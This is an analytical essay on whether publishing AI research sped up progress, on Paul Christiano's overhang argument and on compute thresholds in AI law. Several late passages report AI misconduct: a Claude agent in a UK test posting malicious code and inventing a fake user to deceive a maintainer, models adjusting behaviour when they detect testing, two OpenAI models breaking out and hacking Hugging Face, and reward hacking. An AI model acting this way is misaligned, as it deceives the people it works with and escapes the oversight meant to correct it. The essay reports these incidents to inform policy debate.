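Here t is the number of years since the start, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Across many versions of the formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. At that rate, the compute needed would halve 14.4 times in nine years, falling by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive and note that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

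A weakness of such estimates is that they compare models from different developers as well as different years. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill argues that companies with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms, which can distort the fit. The fitted formula gives extra text a far smaller effect than experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, so it attributes too much progress to the passage of time. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high. If that applied to the whole result, the estimate for nine years of progress would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

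Simpler comparisons have their own problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimated how much models improved on a fixed compute budget, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example where the method fails. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million.

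An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers can change one thing at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, first appeared in November 2025 and has since been revised. They trained LSTMs, transformers of the 2017 kind and modern transformers on the same text, at a range of sizes, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For the part of the loss that training can still remove, they found:

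- transformer: loss above the floor ∝ C^−0.093
- LSTM: loss above the floor ∝ C^−0.067

Ten times the compute therefore removes 19% of the remaining loss for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. Within the experiments it rose from 8-fold to 29-fold. Extended to the compute budgets of 2017, it comes to about 77-fold. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the total looks like this:

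| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All of them | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Two changes, which came from three of the five publications at issue, make up 88% of the total. The rest comes from smaller changes to the transformer and from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

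These estimates come from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. If the measured difference between the two exponents were off by up to 25% in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI reported a total of more than 20,000-fold in its review of an earlier version, which extended the same curves to 10²³ FLOP.

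Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from DeepMind's rule using DeepMind's published formula, rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed that developers followed OpenAI's rule before 2022 and DeepMind's afterwards. They don't know which rule many of the models followed, so they say the calculation is not causal evidence. Their caution is justified, because neither GPT-3 nor Megatron-Turing followed OpenAI's rule closely. The calculation also uses DeepMind's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the same steps give a gain of about 2.3-fold.

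However accurately an efficiency gain is measured, its size depends on the alternative used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues find that efficiency grows by about 63% a year when they compare a series of ever larger modern transformers with LSTMs, but not at all when they compare the same series with ordinary transformers. To estimate the effect of a publication, the right comparison is with whatever rivals would have used without it. For the transformer, that alternative was partly Facebook's convolutional network, which was already better than an LSTM at translation, so the gain was smaller than a comparison with LSTMs suggests.

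Multiplying the gains from separate papers will probably overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four improvements made since 2017. Measured one at a time, the four gains multiply to 3.55-fold, but undoing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold.

Much of the progress may not have come from publications about model design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took seven published training recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. (The second figure matches the one for DeepMind's rule by coincidence.) They warn against concluding that model research mattered little, since many innovations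 keep very large training runs from failing, and this benefit doesn't show up as a saving in small runs.

Because the transformer's gains grow with compute, a company with a large budget gets more out of it than a university does, so publishing it may have helped the biggest companies most. If a method helps mainly at scale, controlling chips matters more than controlling papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats gains that grow with compute as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on compute.

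### How long rivals took

Replication lags are at least based on actual events. The most detailed record is Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 and eight similar models, summarized in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Seven of the nine meet Cottier's definition of "GPT-3-like", which requires at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first equally good model whose parameters outside researchers could obtain was OPT-175B. Meta released it 23 months after GPT-3, and researchers had to apply for access.

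The lag between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates are compared. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it for another year, so outsiders at the time would have counted 19 months. OpenAI had also waited to announce its model. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, 14 months before Gopher. The seven-month lag measures how quickly DeepMind moved once it could read about GPT-3, while the 14-month lag estimates how far behind OpenAI it was.

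Cottier also estimated what particular pieces of information were worth to the groups that followed:

| Information | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which OpenAI published | Saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate the model | 1 to 20% |
| Public training code, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved two months | 1 to 6 months |
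| Public training code, for OPT-175B | Would have saved two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough public dataset and the code to prepare it, for GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

GPT-NeoX-20B came from EleutherAI, an independent collective that relied on donated computing. Meta had more engineers and could write its own software faster, so the same missing code delayed it a quarter as long. DeepMind and Google probably needed none of this. In Cottier's view, they already had the chips, text and engineers but lacked the insight that such models were so useful and improved so predictably. If so, withholding details from a paper would slow small groups but barely affect the strongest rivals.

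A lag measures how fast rivals moved with access to a publication, but the publication's effect also depends on how fast they would have moved without it. Other conditions also change during the lag. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Some of the 23-month lag may therefore have been a wait for cheaper computing. Rivals may also not want to replicate a model. Nine other GPT-3-like models came before OPT-175B, and none was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, since a company gets more attention for something new.

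### Independent finds and expert guesses

When two groups make the same discovery independently, the time between them suggests how much later it would have come without the first group. OpenAI's scaling laws came four months after Rosenfeld's formula, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reasoning models came out less than a day apart. But the record of such cases is incomplete, because publication usually ends other groups' search. A group that was three months from the same result will read the paper and change its plans, leaving no record of how close it was.

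Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that another developer had shelved a near-copy of GPT-3 for this reason. Such a developer would probably have adapted the work and published something within six months, and nobody did. Cottier estimates overall that without the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers, it would have taken six months for anyone else to either build a model with GPT-3's abilities or discover the laws behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

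Some of the width of that range is unavoidable, because chance affects when a result is found. Suppose five groups could find a result, and each has a 3% chance of doing so in any month. The next find then comes after about seven months on average, but there is a 14% chance that it comes in the first month and a 6% chance that it takes more than a year and a half. Even someone who knew the odds exactly would have to give a range much like Cottier's.

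The evidence for the six-month estimate is thin, though. One researcher at a safety laboratory told Cottier that GPT-3 probably pushed others towards large models about a year early. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said it "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, where scaling work had already begun. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier also estimates, with the same interval, that GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by six months. Both estimates rest on the same evidence, so they don't confirm each other.

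Experts are also judging what would have happened without the publication, which they could not observe. People who built on a result may find it obvious afterwards, and people who produced it have reasons to think it was either important or inevitable. Expert estimates are still needed, because measurements of compute can't show what a research manager at Google would have approved in 2020 without the publication.

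### Turning a gain into months

Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early, which is separate from the six months, shows one way to convert spending into time. It asks when the trend in training compute would have reached GPT-3's level:

| Evidence | How early GPT-3 came | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models that use ten times the average | 2 months | 50% |
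| The researcher's remark about a year | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is about 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. The first row is an average of several trend lines, with estimates ranging from 9 to 75 months. GPT-3 appears two years early or hardly early, depending mostly on whether one compares it with a typical model or with the most expensive ones. The dispute over ChatGPT had the same weakness, since two people who agreed about the money reached estimates ranging from one to sixteen weeks.

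A compute-equivalent gain can be converted in a similar way. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. At that rate, a gain of G is worth

12 × ln G / ln 4.1 months

of growth. For the 3.7-fold gain from DeepMind's rule, that is 12 × 1.31 / 1.41, or about 11 months. With the corrected constants, it is about seven.

It would be a mistake to conclude that publishing the rule moved AI forward by 11 months. Suppose DeepMind had kept it secret and a rival had found it six months later. Until then, the rival would have trained models about as good as those it could have trained 11 months earlier with the rule. Now take a capability that the rival would have reached in month 2 with the paper in hand. Without the rule, growth in compute alone would get it there in month 13, but the rival finds the rule in month 6 and catches up at once, four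 months late. A capability due in month 8 isn't late at all. (Training a new model takes time, which would add a few months to these delays.)

The delay from withholding a method is at most the gain measured in months or the time until someone else finds it, whichever is shorter. For large gains, the second is shorter. The transformer's 77-fold advantage is worth about three years of growth, but if another group would have found a similar design within two years, the delay is at most two years, and measuring the gain more precisely wouldn't change that limit.

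After the six months, the only lasting effect comes from what the rival lost during them. If its weaker models attracted 10% less investment in that time, and progress is proportional to investment, the rival would end up 10% of six months behind, or about 18 days. The lasting effect would be larger if the rival or its backers gave up on language models, and close to zero if nobody outside noticed that its models were weaker.

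### The five publications compared

The lag in the table is the time from a paper's publication to a rival's first comparable model. The last two columns give a rough guess at the delay if only that paper had stayed secret, and the level of confidence in that guess.

| Publication | Size of gain | Earlier independent finds | Replication lag | Delay without it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
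| Transformer | About 10-fold to 352-fold, depending on scale and method | None, but Facebook came close | 12 months (GPT-1) | 6 months to 2 years | Low |
| Scaling laws | Nearly 3-fold for the training rule, unmeasured for the forecast | Baidu in 2017, Rosenfeld's group in 2019 | 11 months (Gopher), with GPT-3 in between | About 4 months | Medium |
| Compute-optimal training | 2.3-fold to 3.7-fold | None published, though OpenAI may have known | 11 months (LLaMA) | At most 7 to 11 months | Low |
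| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9-fold on many tests, at ten times the running cost | Several, from July 2020 | Almost none for anyone with a large model | 3 to 6 months | Medium |
| RLHF on GPT-3 | More than 3,900-fold at following instructions, none on many tests | Smaller projects, such as Böhm's in 2019 | 6 months (DeepMind), 16 months (Meta) | 1 to 2 months | Medium |

(The range for the transformer starts at about 10-fold because Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.)

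The size of the gain is a poor guide to the delay. RLHF has by far the largest gain but probably the shortest delay, because most of the method was already public. For the scaling laws, the main uncertainty is how much they persuaded people, which none of these methods measures well.

The transformer and compute-optimal training are more likely to have sped up AI development, because both gains were large enough to matter and nobody else is known to have published either result first. The gain from compute-optimal training limits its effect to less than a year, however long rivals might have taken to notice the mistake. The transformer's gain sets no such limit within the plausible range, so its effect depends almost entirely on how soon somebody else would have found the design.

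## The argument that early publication prevents a later jump

Developing AI a few months sooner does harm only if people would have used those months well. Some people who fear advanced AI accept that publishing a finding speeds up progress a little, but still argue for publishing it. They think progress held back now tends to arrive later in a jump, when AI is more powerful and people have less time to react. Their argument depends on overhang, which is capability that existing resources would allow but nobody has yet achieved.

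### What can build up unused

Chips are the simplest example of an overhang. Suppose the compute a company could buy doubles every year, but for three years nobody trains a larger model. The first company to spend the full amount then scales up eightfold in one step, instead of doubling once a year. DeepMind could have afforded a model on GPT-3's scale before OpenAI built one, so some of the compute that companies could buy was going unused in 2020. A published scaling law might reduce the overhang by persuading companies to spend sooner and in smaller steps.

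Good methods can also go unused. OpenAI's mistaken rule for splitting a compute budget went uncorrected for 26 months, and DeepMind's correction then cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four. If DeepMind had not published the correction and budgets had kept growing, the next group to find it would have applied the same saving to a more powerful model. Publishing a method early spreads the improvement while models are still weak.

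A finished model can also have abilities that nobody has noticed. For a time, few people knew that GPT-3 could work through problems step by step. People can reduce this kind of overhang by publishing test questions, scores and transcripts, without publishing anything about how to train a model.

A jump is dangerous partly because companies and governments plan around the AI they have already seen. Conjecture quotes another defender of the argument, who adds that a misaligned AI could take over more easily if plenty of spare compute and efficient algorithms were already available.

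Slowing AI down can also create an overhang. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on proposals to pause AI, warns that campaigners might get only a temporary ban on large training runs, while companies could still improve algorithms, hardware and the later stages of training. When the ban ended, developers could use all of those improvements at once.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano set out the argument in July 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had asked him to explain his views in public. He wanted the group to share its test tasks, results and impressions of what models did well and badly. He would even have shared details of agent design that slightly improved on the state of the art, if the group couldn't easily separate them from the results. The group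 was more cautious, and left out the transcripts and the details of its agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer.

An agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model to plan, act and check its work. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered, a little more money could suddenly make AI much more capable. Christiano called this "dry tinder". Work on agents in 2023 would make easy improvements that better-funded teams would otherwise make later, all at once.

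He thought the same reasoning applied to some extent to most investment in 2023. If AI companies bought every available chip, they could train bigger models the next year. The next increase would have to wait until the manufacturer TSMC made more chips, and the one after that would require new factories.

Christiano also thought an extra day was worth more later, because more people work on the risks as AI becomes risky, and they can study failures in systems close to the ones they fear. Governments, he argued, react mainly to what AI can already do. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

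Finally, he expected outsiders to learn more from publication than developers would. People who work with language models every day already know them well, while legislators and scientists in other fields depend on published evidence. The people pushing hardest to go faster were already short of chips and trained staff, so a few more enthusiasts would add little speed. Developers could still learn something about safety, though, because a company that underestimates its model may protect it badly or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use.

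### Half a day back for every day

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later on. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days.

Suppose that without publication, powerful AI arrives on day 1,000 and dangerous AI on day 1,400. Publication brings powerful AI forward by ten days, to day 990. Because fewer easy improvements are left, getting from powerful to dangerous AI then takes 405 days instead of 400, so dangerous AI arrives on day 1,395. People have ten fewer days to prepare with weak models and five more to prepare with powerful ones.

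Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a later day is worth. If it is worth v present days, and each day of acceleration returns r days, then

net value = v × r − 1.

Christiano guessed that v is about 2, which gives:

| Days returned (r) | Value of the returned days | Net value | Dangerous AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 days |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 | 0.1 days |

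At his central guesses the trade breaks even, but he called it "probably" positive because he thought a day later on might often be worth much more than two days now. If it were worth four, getting back a quarter of a day for each day lost would be enough to break even. Dangerous AI still arrives earlier in every row, so the trade is a bad one for anyone whose only aim is to delay it.

Christiano added in a footnote that the return can also be negative. If every kind of progress sped up by a day, dangerous AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so the average return must be zero. He estimated that the return is positive for software and spending on AI, and well below zero for increases in the supply and quality of chips. The return is highest in areas with little investment, because they would otherwise expand easily later.

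This weakens the argument as a defence of the publications in dispute. Christiano thought it mattered more for agents than for making language models more efficient, which is what the transformer and compute-optimal training did. It is less clear whether the argument supports publishing scaling laws. They gave companies a reason to buy chips that already existed, which reduces an overhang, but the resulting demand also pays for new chip factories, and he expected the return on those to be negative.

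The case for sharing test results doesn't depend on this trade. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 20%, for example, acceleration would add 2 to 4%. He gave no calculation for the ratio, which depends almost entirely on the assumption that people act on what they learn.

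### Four objections

Conjecture had attacked the overhang argument five months earlier, in reply to Christiano's defence of RLHF. It saw "no clear distinction" between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. This is right about methods, because whoever shows that GPT-3 can reason in steps also shows everyone how to make it do so. A test score reveals less, but it can still show that a capability is possible. OpenAI announced o1 without its method, and the announcement probably helped rivals more than the method would have. This counts against Christiano's view that outsiders learn the most.

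Conjecture also pointed out that nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so each advance is a gamble at worse odds than the last. Christiano could answer that ignorance doesn't remove the danger. If existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, he wrote, by far the most important thing would be to notice this and slow down before building stronger ones. He also argued that keeping the public ignorant could easily lead to catastrophe, so silence isn't the cautious default.

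Another objection is that progress builds on itself. A single gain in efficiency doesn't make the lead in time grow, but early success could if it attracts money and people who then make further progress. In Christiano's terms, r would be negative. If r were −0.5, a day of acceleration would bring dangerous AI forward by a day and a half and lose two days' value. Christiano had heard this argument, but thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite view.

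Some research also takes years because its steps must be done in order, each depending on the one before. For that work, a later day is worth no more than a present one (v = 1), so the trade loses value whenever a day lost now gains back less than a full day later. Christiano acknowledged "some dependence on serial time" without estimating it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the dependence is large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. But some research can't begin until strong models exist. Debate between AI systems, for example, needed much larger models than Christiano had expected before it showed interesting results.

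The last objection is that people may see a warning and do nothing. If they responded only a tenth as much as Christiano expected, the benefits of sharing would be no larger than the costs even at the top of his range.

### Did early investment slow later growth?

Companies have invested huge sums since 2023, and progress has not visibly slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published that November, discusses METR's finding that AI progress had doubled.

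None of this directly refutes Christiano, because progress might have been even faster if companies had started spending later. He also hadn't predicted a slowdown by now. In 2023 he expected AI to scale up through five more factors of ten "distressingly quickly". But he cited ten years of observations to support his view, and the three years since then fit the momentum view at least as well as his.

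His argument also depends on a shortage that money can't quickly relieve. He imagined humanity training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because further progress would have needed a lot of human labour and prohibitive spending. Human labour now limits progress less. Christiano's main short-term worry in 2026 was that AI is doing more and more of the work of developing AI, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In that case, early progress supplies labour for later progress, and less of the lost time is recovered later. Christiano had anticipated this in 2023, but thought that it would also make later time more valuable and that the two effects would cancel out.

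The other half of the overhang argument also depends on momentum. A forum post by wolajacy (2026), *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, describes an investment "flywheel" and claims that progress no longer looks exponential after adjusting for the amount invested. If a pause broke that momentum, wolajacy expects investors to leave and AI to stagnate. The held-back progress would then not arrive in a later jump, because nobody would be paying for it. The evidence for this is thin and rests partly on how easily investors panic, but it shows that an overhang leads to a jump only if funding continues.

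### Transparent agents or reinforcement learning?

Christiano's second reason for not minding faster progress on agents was that he considered them unusually safe. People can understand and check each step, and nobody has to reward the whole system for reaching a measurable goal. He thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

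Critics replied that developers would train agents end to end, rewarding them for results on long, complicated tasks. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably less than RLHF had. The critics were right about this. Reinforcement learning on final answers produced o1 and R1 and raised scores on competition mathematics several-fold. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* described a growing reliance on post-training and more secrecy about it.

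Christiano correctly bet that the gap between a model's snap answers and its step-by-step answers would widen, and reasoning models do write out long chains of thought that people can partly read. But training for results also brought the reward hacking he had hoped to postpone. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 lecture, Christiano described how a Claude agent, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, posted malicious code on GitHub and then invented a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

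This weakens the case for speeding up agents, but not the separate case for publishing what they can do. That lecture is a good example of what Christiano wanted in 2023, since the lecturer used a government body's test to warn a general audience. But such tests are getting harder to interpret. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that the lecturer said in the same series that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour.

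### Did visible capability bring action?

Governments did respond to the models of 2022 and 2023. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for testing AI in November 2023, and Christiano later led safety work at the American one. But public alarm in 2026 came mostly from incidents. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) admits he thought little of it when Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned over the risk of human extinction. The resignation became a national story after a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post by an advocate of pausing, calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely" after a string of incidents, above all that breach. It says researchers had sounded optimistic a few months before.

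In 2023 Christiano expected information about capabilities to be an extremely important driver of policy unless there were major warning shots, such as an AI taking over a data centre. The incidents support his claim that people respond to dangers they can see. They are weaker evidence for the value of publication, because nobody had to publish a test result for the breach to make news.

The response has also fallen well short of a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for "pacing" the frontier, but Lifland notes that Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) suggests that pacing would suit the leading companies because it would give them time to reduce overhangs that their own new models create. Some people still think it is too early to stop. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate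 between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, is subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

### What Christiano says now

By November 2026 Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said in Toronto that the chance of an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

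He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said "they should stop that right now" about improvements that could spread or be quickly stolen. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve.

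This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because in 2023 Christiano defended publishing what models can do but already called further acceleration harmful on balance. He also thought that time becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. By that reasoning, time is especially valuable now if superintelligence may be a year away.

But his point about theft exposes a gap in the earlier argument. Extra time later helps only if developers can use it to slow down. If a rival can copy the leader's methods, stopping for safety may just let the rival go ahead. Publishing a method creates the same problem without any theft, so publication can shrink an overhang and still leave developers less room to act on what people learn.

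A pause on algorithms would also create an overhang, because companies would keep installing chips and researchers would keep having ideas. If faster progress after the pause made up half the lost time, as Christiano guessed in 2023 that it would for agents, a twelve-month pause would delay dangerous AI by only six months. But companies would still have the full twelve months to secure their systems.

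## What governments and safety researchers gained from public scaling laws

In arguing for sharing, Christiano assumed that outsiders would make good use of what they learned. Scaling laws offer a partial test of that assumption, because people outside the AI companies have worked with them for years. Lawmakers used the link between compute and ability to decide which models to regulate, and forecasters used it to estimate when powerful AI might arrive. Safety researchers used the same method to study how models change as they get larger.

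### Compute thresholds in law

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model is released can't test it until it has been trained, but its developer has to plan the training compute in advance. Scaling laws connect the amount of compute to danger because more compute lowers loss, lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and a more capable model can do more harm. Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute "risk-tracking" for this reason in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

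President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold no model on the market had reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold | Status in late 2026 |
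|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted, amended in March 2026 to match California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Draft federal bill |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In California, every developer of a model above the threshold must report safety incidents and publish a transparency report, according to the National Law Review. Developers with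 revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments.

Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Scaling laws give no reason to prefer either threshold, because loss falls smoothly as compute grows and no point on the curve marks where a model becomes dangerous. DeepMind's corrected formula, extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind it, gives a loss of about 1.91 at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.88 at the American threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold can identify the leading models at a given time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using one to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability.

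A fixed number won't do that for long. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the line instead moved with the field, at a tenth of the largest training run, the median forecast is that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). On that figure, the moving line would currently sit at 10²⁶, where the states already have it. (Sacks was objecting to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵, which he said could burden smaller developers.)

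Both systems allow for revision. The Commission can amend its threshold, and California has to review its definitions every year. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### Would lawmakers have counted compute anyway?

Governments probably would have chosen compute as a measure even without published scaling laws. Erben and colleagues list four advantages of using it. Compute tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. Only the first depends on scaling laws. Cohere, a model developer with a stake in the rules, gives similar practical reasons in *The Limits of Thresholds*. And after GPT-3, anyone could see that larger budgets were producing better models.

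The published research may have kept regulators from using parameter count, though, which is a worse measure than compute. In 2021 developers advertised their models by parameter count, and lawmakers might well have regulated them the same way. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have caught Gopher and missed Chinchilla, which was better and used about the same compute. DeepMind's 2022 paper showed this more than a year before Biden's order. It deserves more of the credit than OpenAI's original scaling laws, which favoured very large models.

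### What the thresholds now miss

By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Turning it into R1 took about another twentieth of that. R1, which matched o1 in competition mathematics, therefore falls below every threshold in the table. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would also not cover DeepSeek's later models, which US government testers had found far easier to hijack and jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than similar American models.

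R1 shows how reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training for reasoning converts compute into ability at a different rate than pretraining does. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but counts every FLOP equally, no matter how much ability it adds.

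Distillation is even harder to count, and California's definition doesn't mention the compute that went into the teacher model. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that a model trained with less compute than the threshold can match frontier ability if it gets enough compute per question. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that this shift toward compute at answer time may be invalidating the assumptions behind training thresholds.

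Even without any of this, a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later. If Whitfill's criticism of such estimates is right, the threshold loses effectiveness much more slowly.

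Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link has weakened but still consider compute the best measure available before deployment. That seems right for a first filter. The largest training runs remain a sensible place to look for the most capable models, as long as nobody assumes that a model below the compute threshold is safe.

A model's compute may also matter less than the law's other terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that no duty under SB 53 applied when two models OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the gap was in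 the law's coverage of those models, not in the 10²⁶ figure.

California is already moving beyond thresholds. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The auditing nonprofit AVERI, quoted in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to classify a company as a large developer, whatever its revenue. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to start legislating in January.

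In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. On that view, a crude threshold succeeds if the reports it triggers help lawmakers replace it.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Around 2020, people used the same public data to make opposite forecasts. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Some people took this as evidence that powerful AI was far off. They argued that if the trend continued, a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Nobody would pay that, they reasoned, so unless human-level AI arrived first, compute would stop growing and an "AI winter" of low investment would follow.

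They overestimated how fast compute was doubling. Later estimates put the doubling time at six to ten months, and Heim and Koessler use roughly six. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute about 200,000-fold, while doubling every six months multiplies it about 1,000-fold, so companies could keep scaling for much longer before running out of money. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws also led forecasters to expect too little from each extra unit of compute, because the laws' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. People who expected rapid progress were closer to the truth, though the pessimists had given reasons that others could check.

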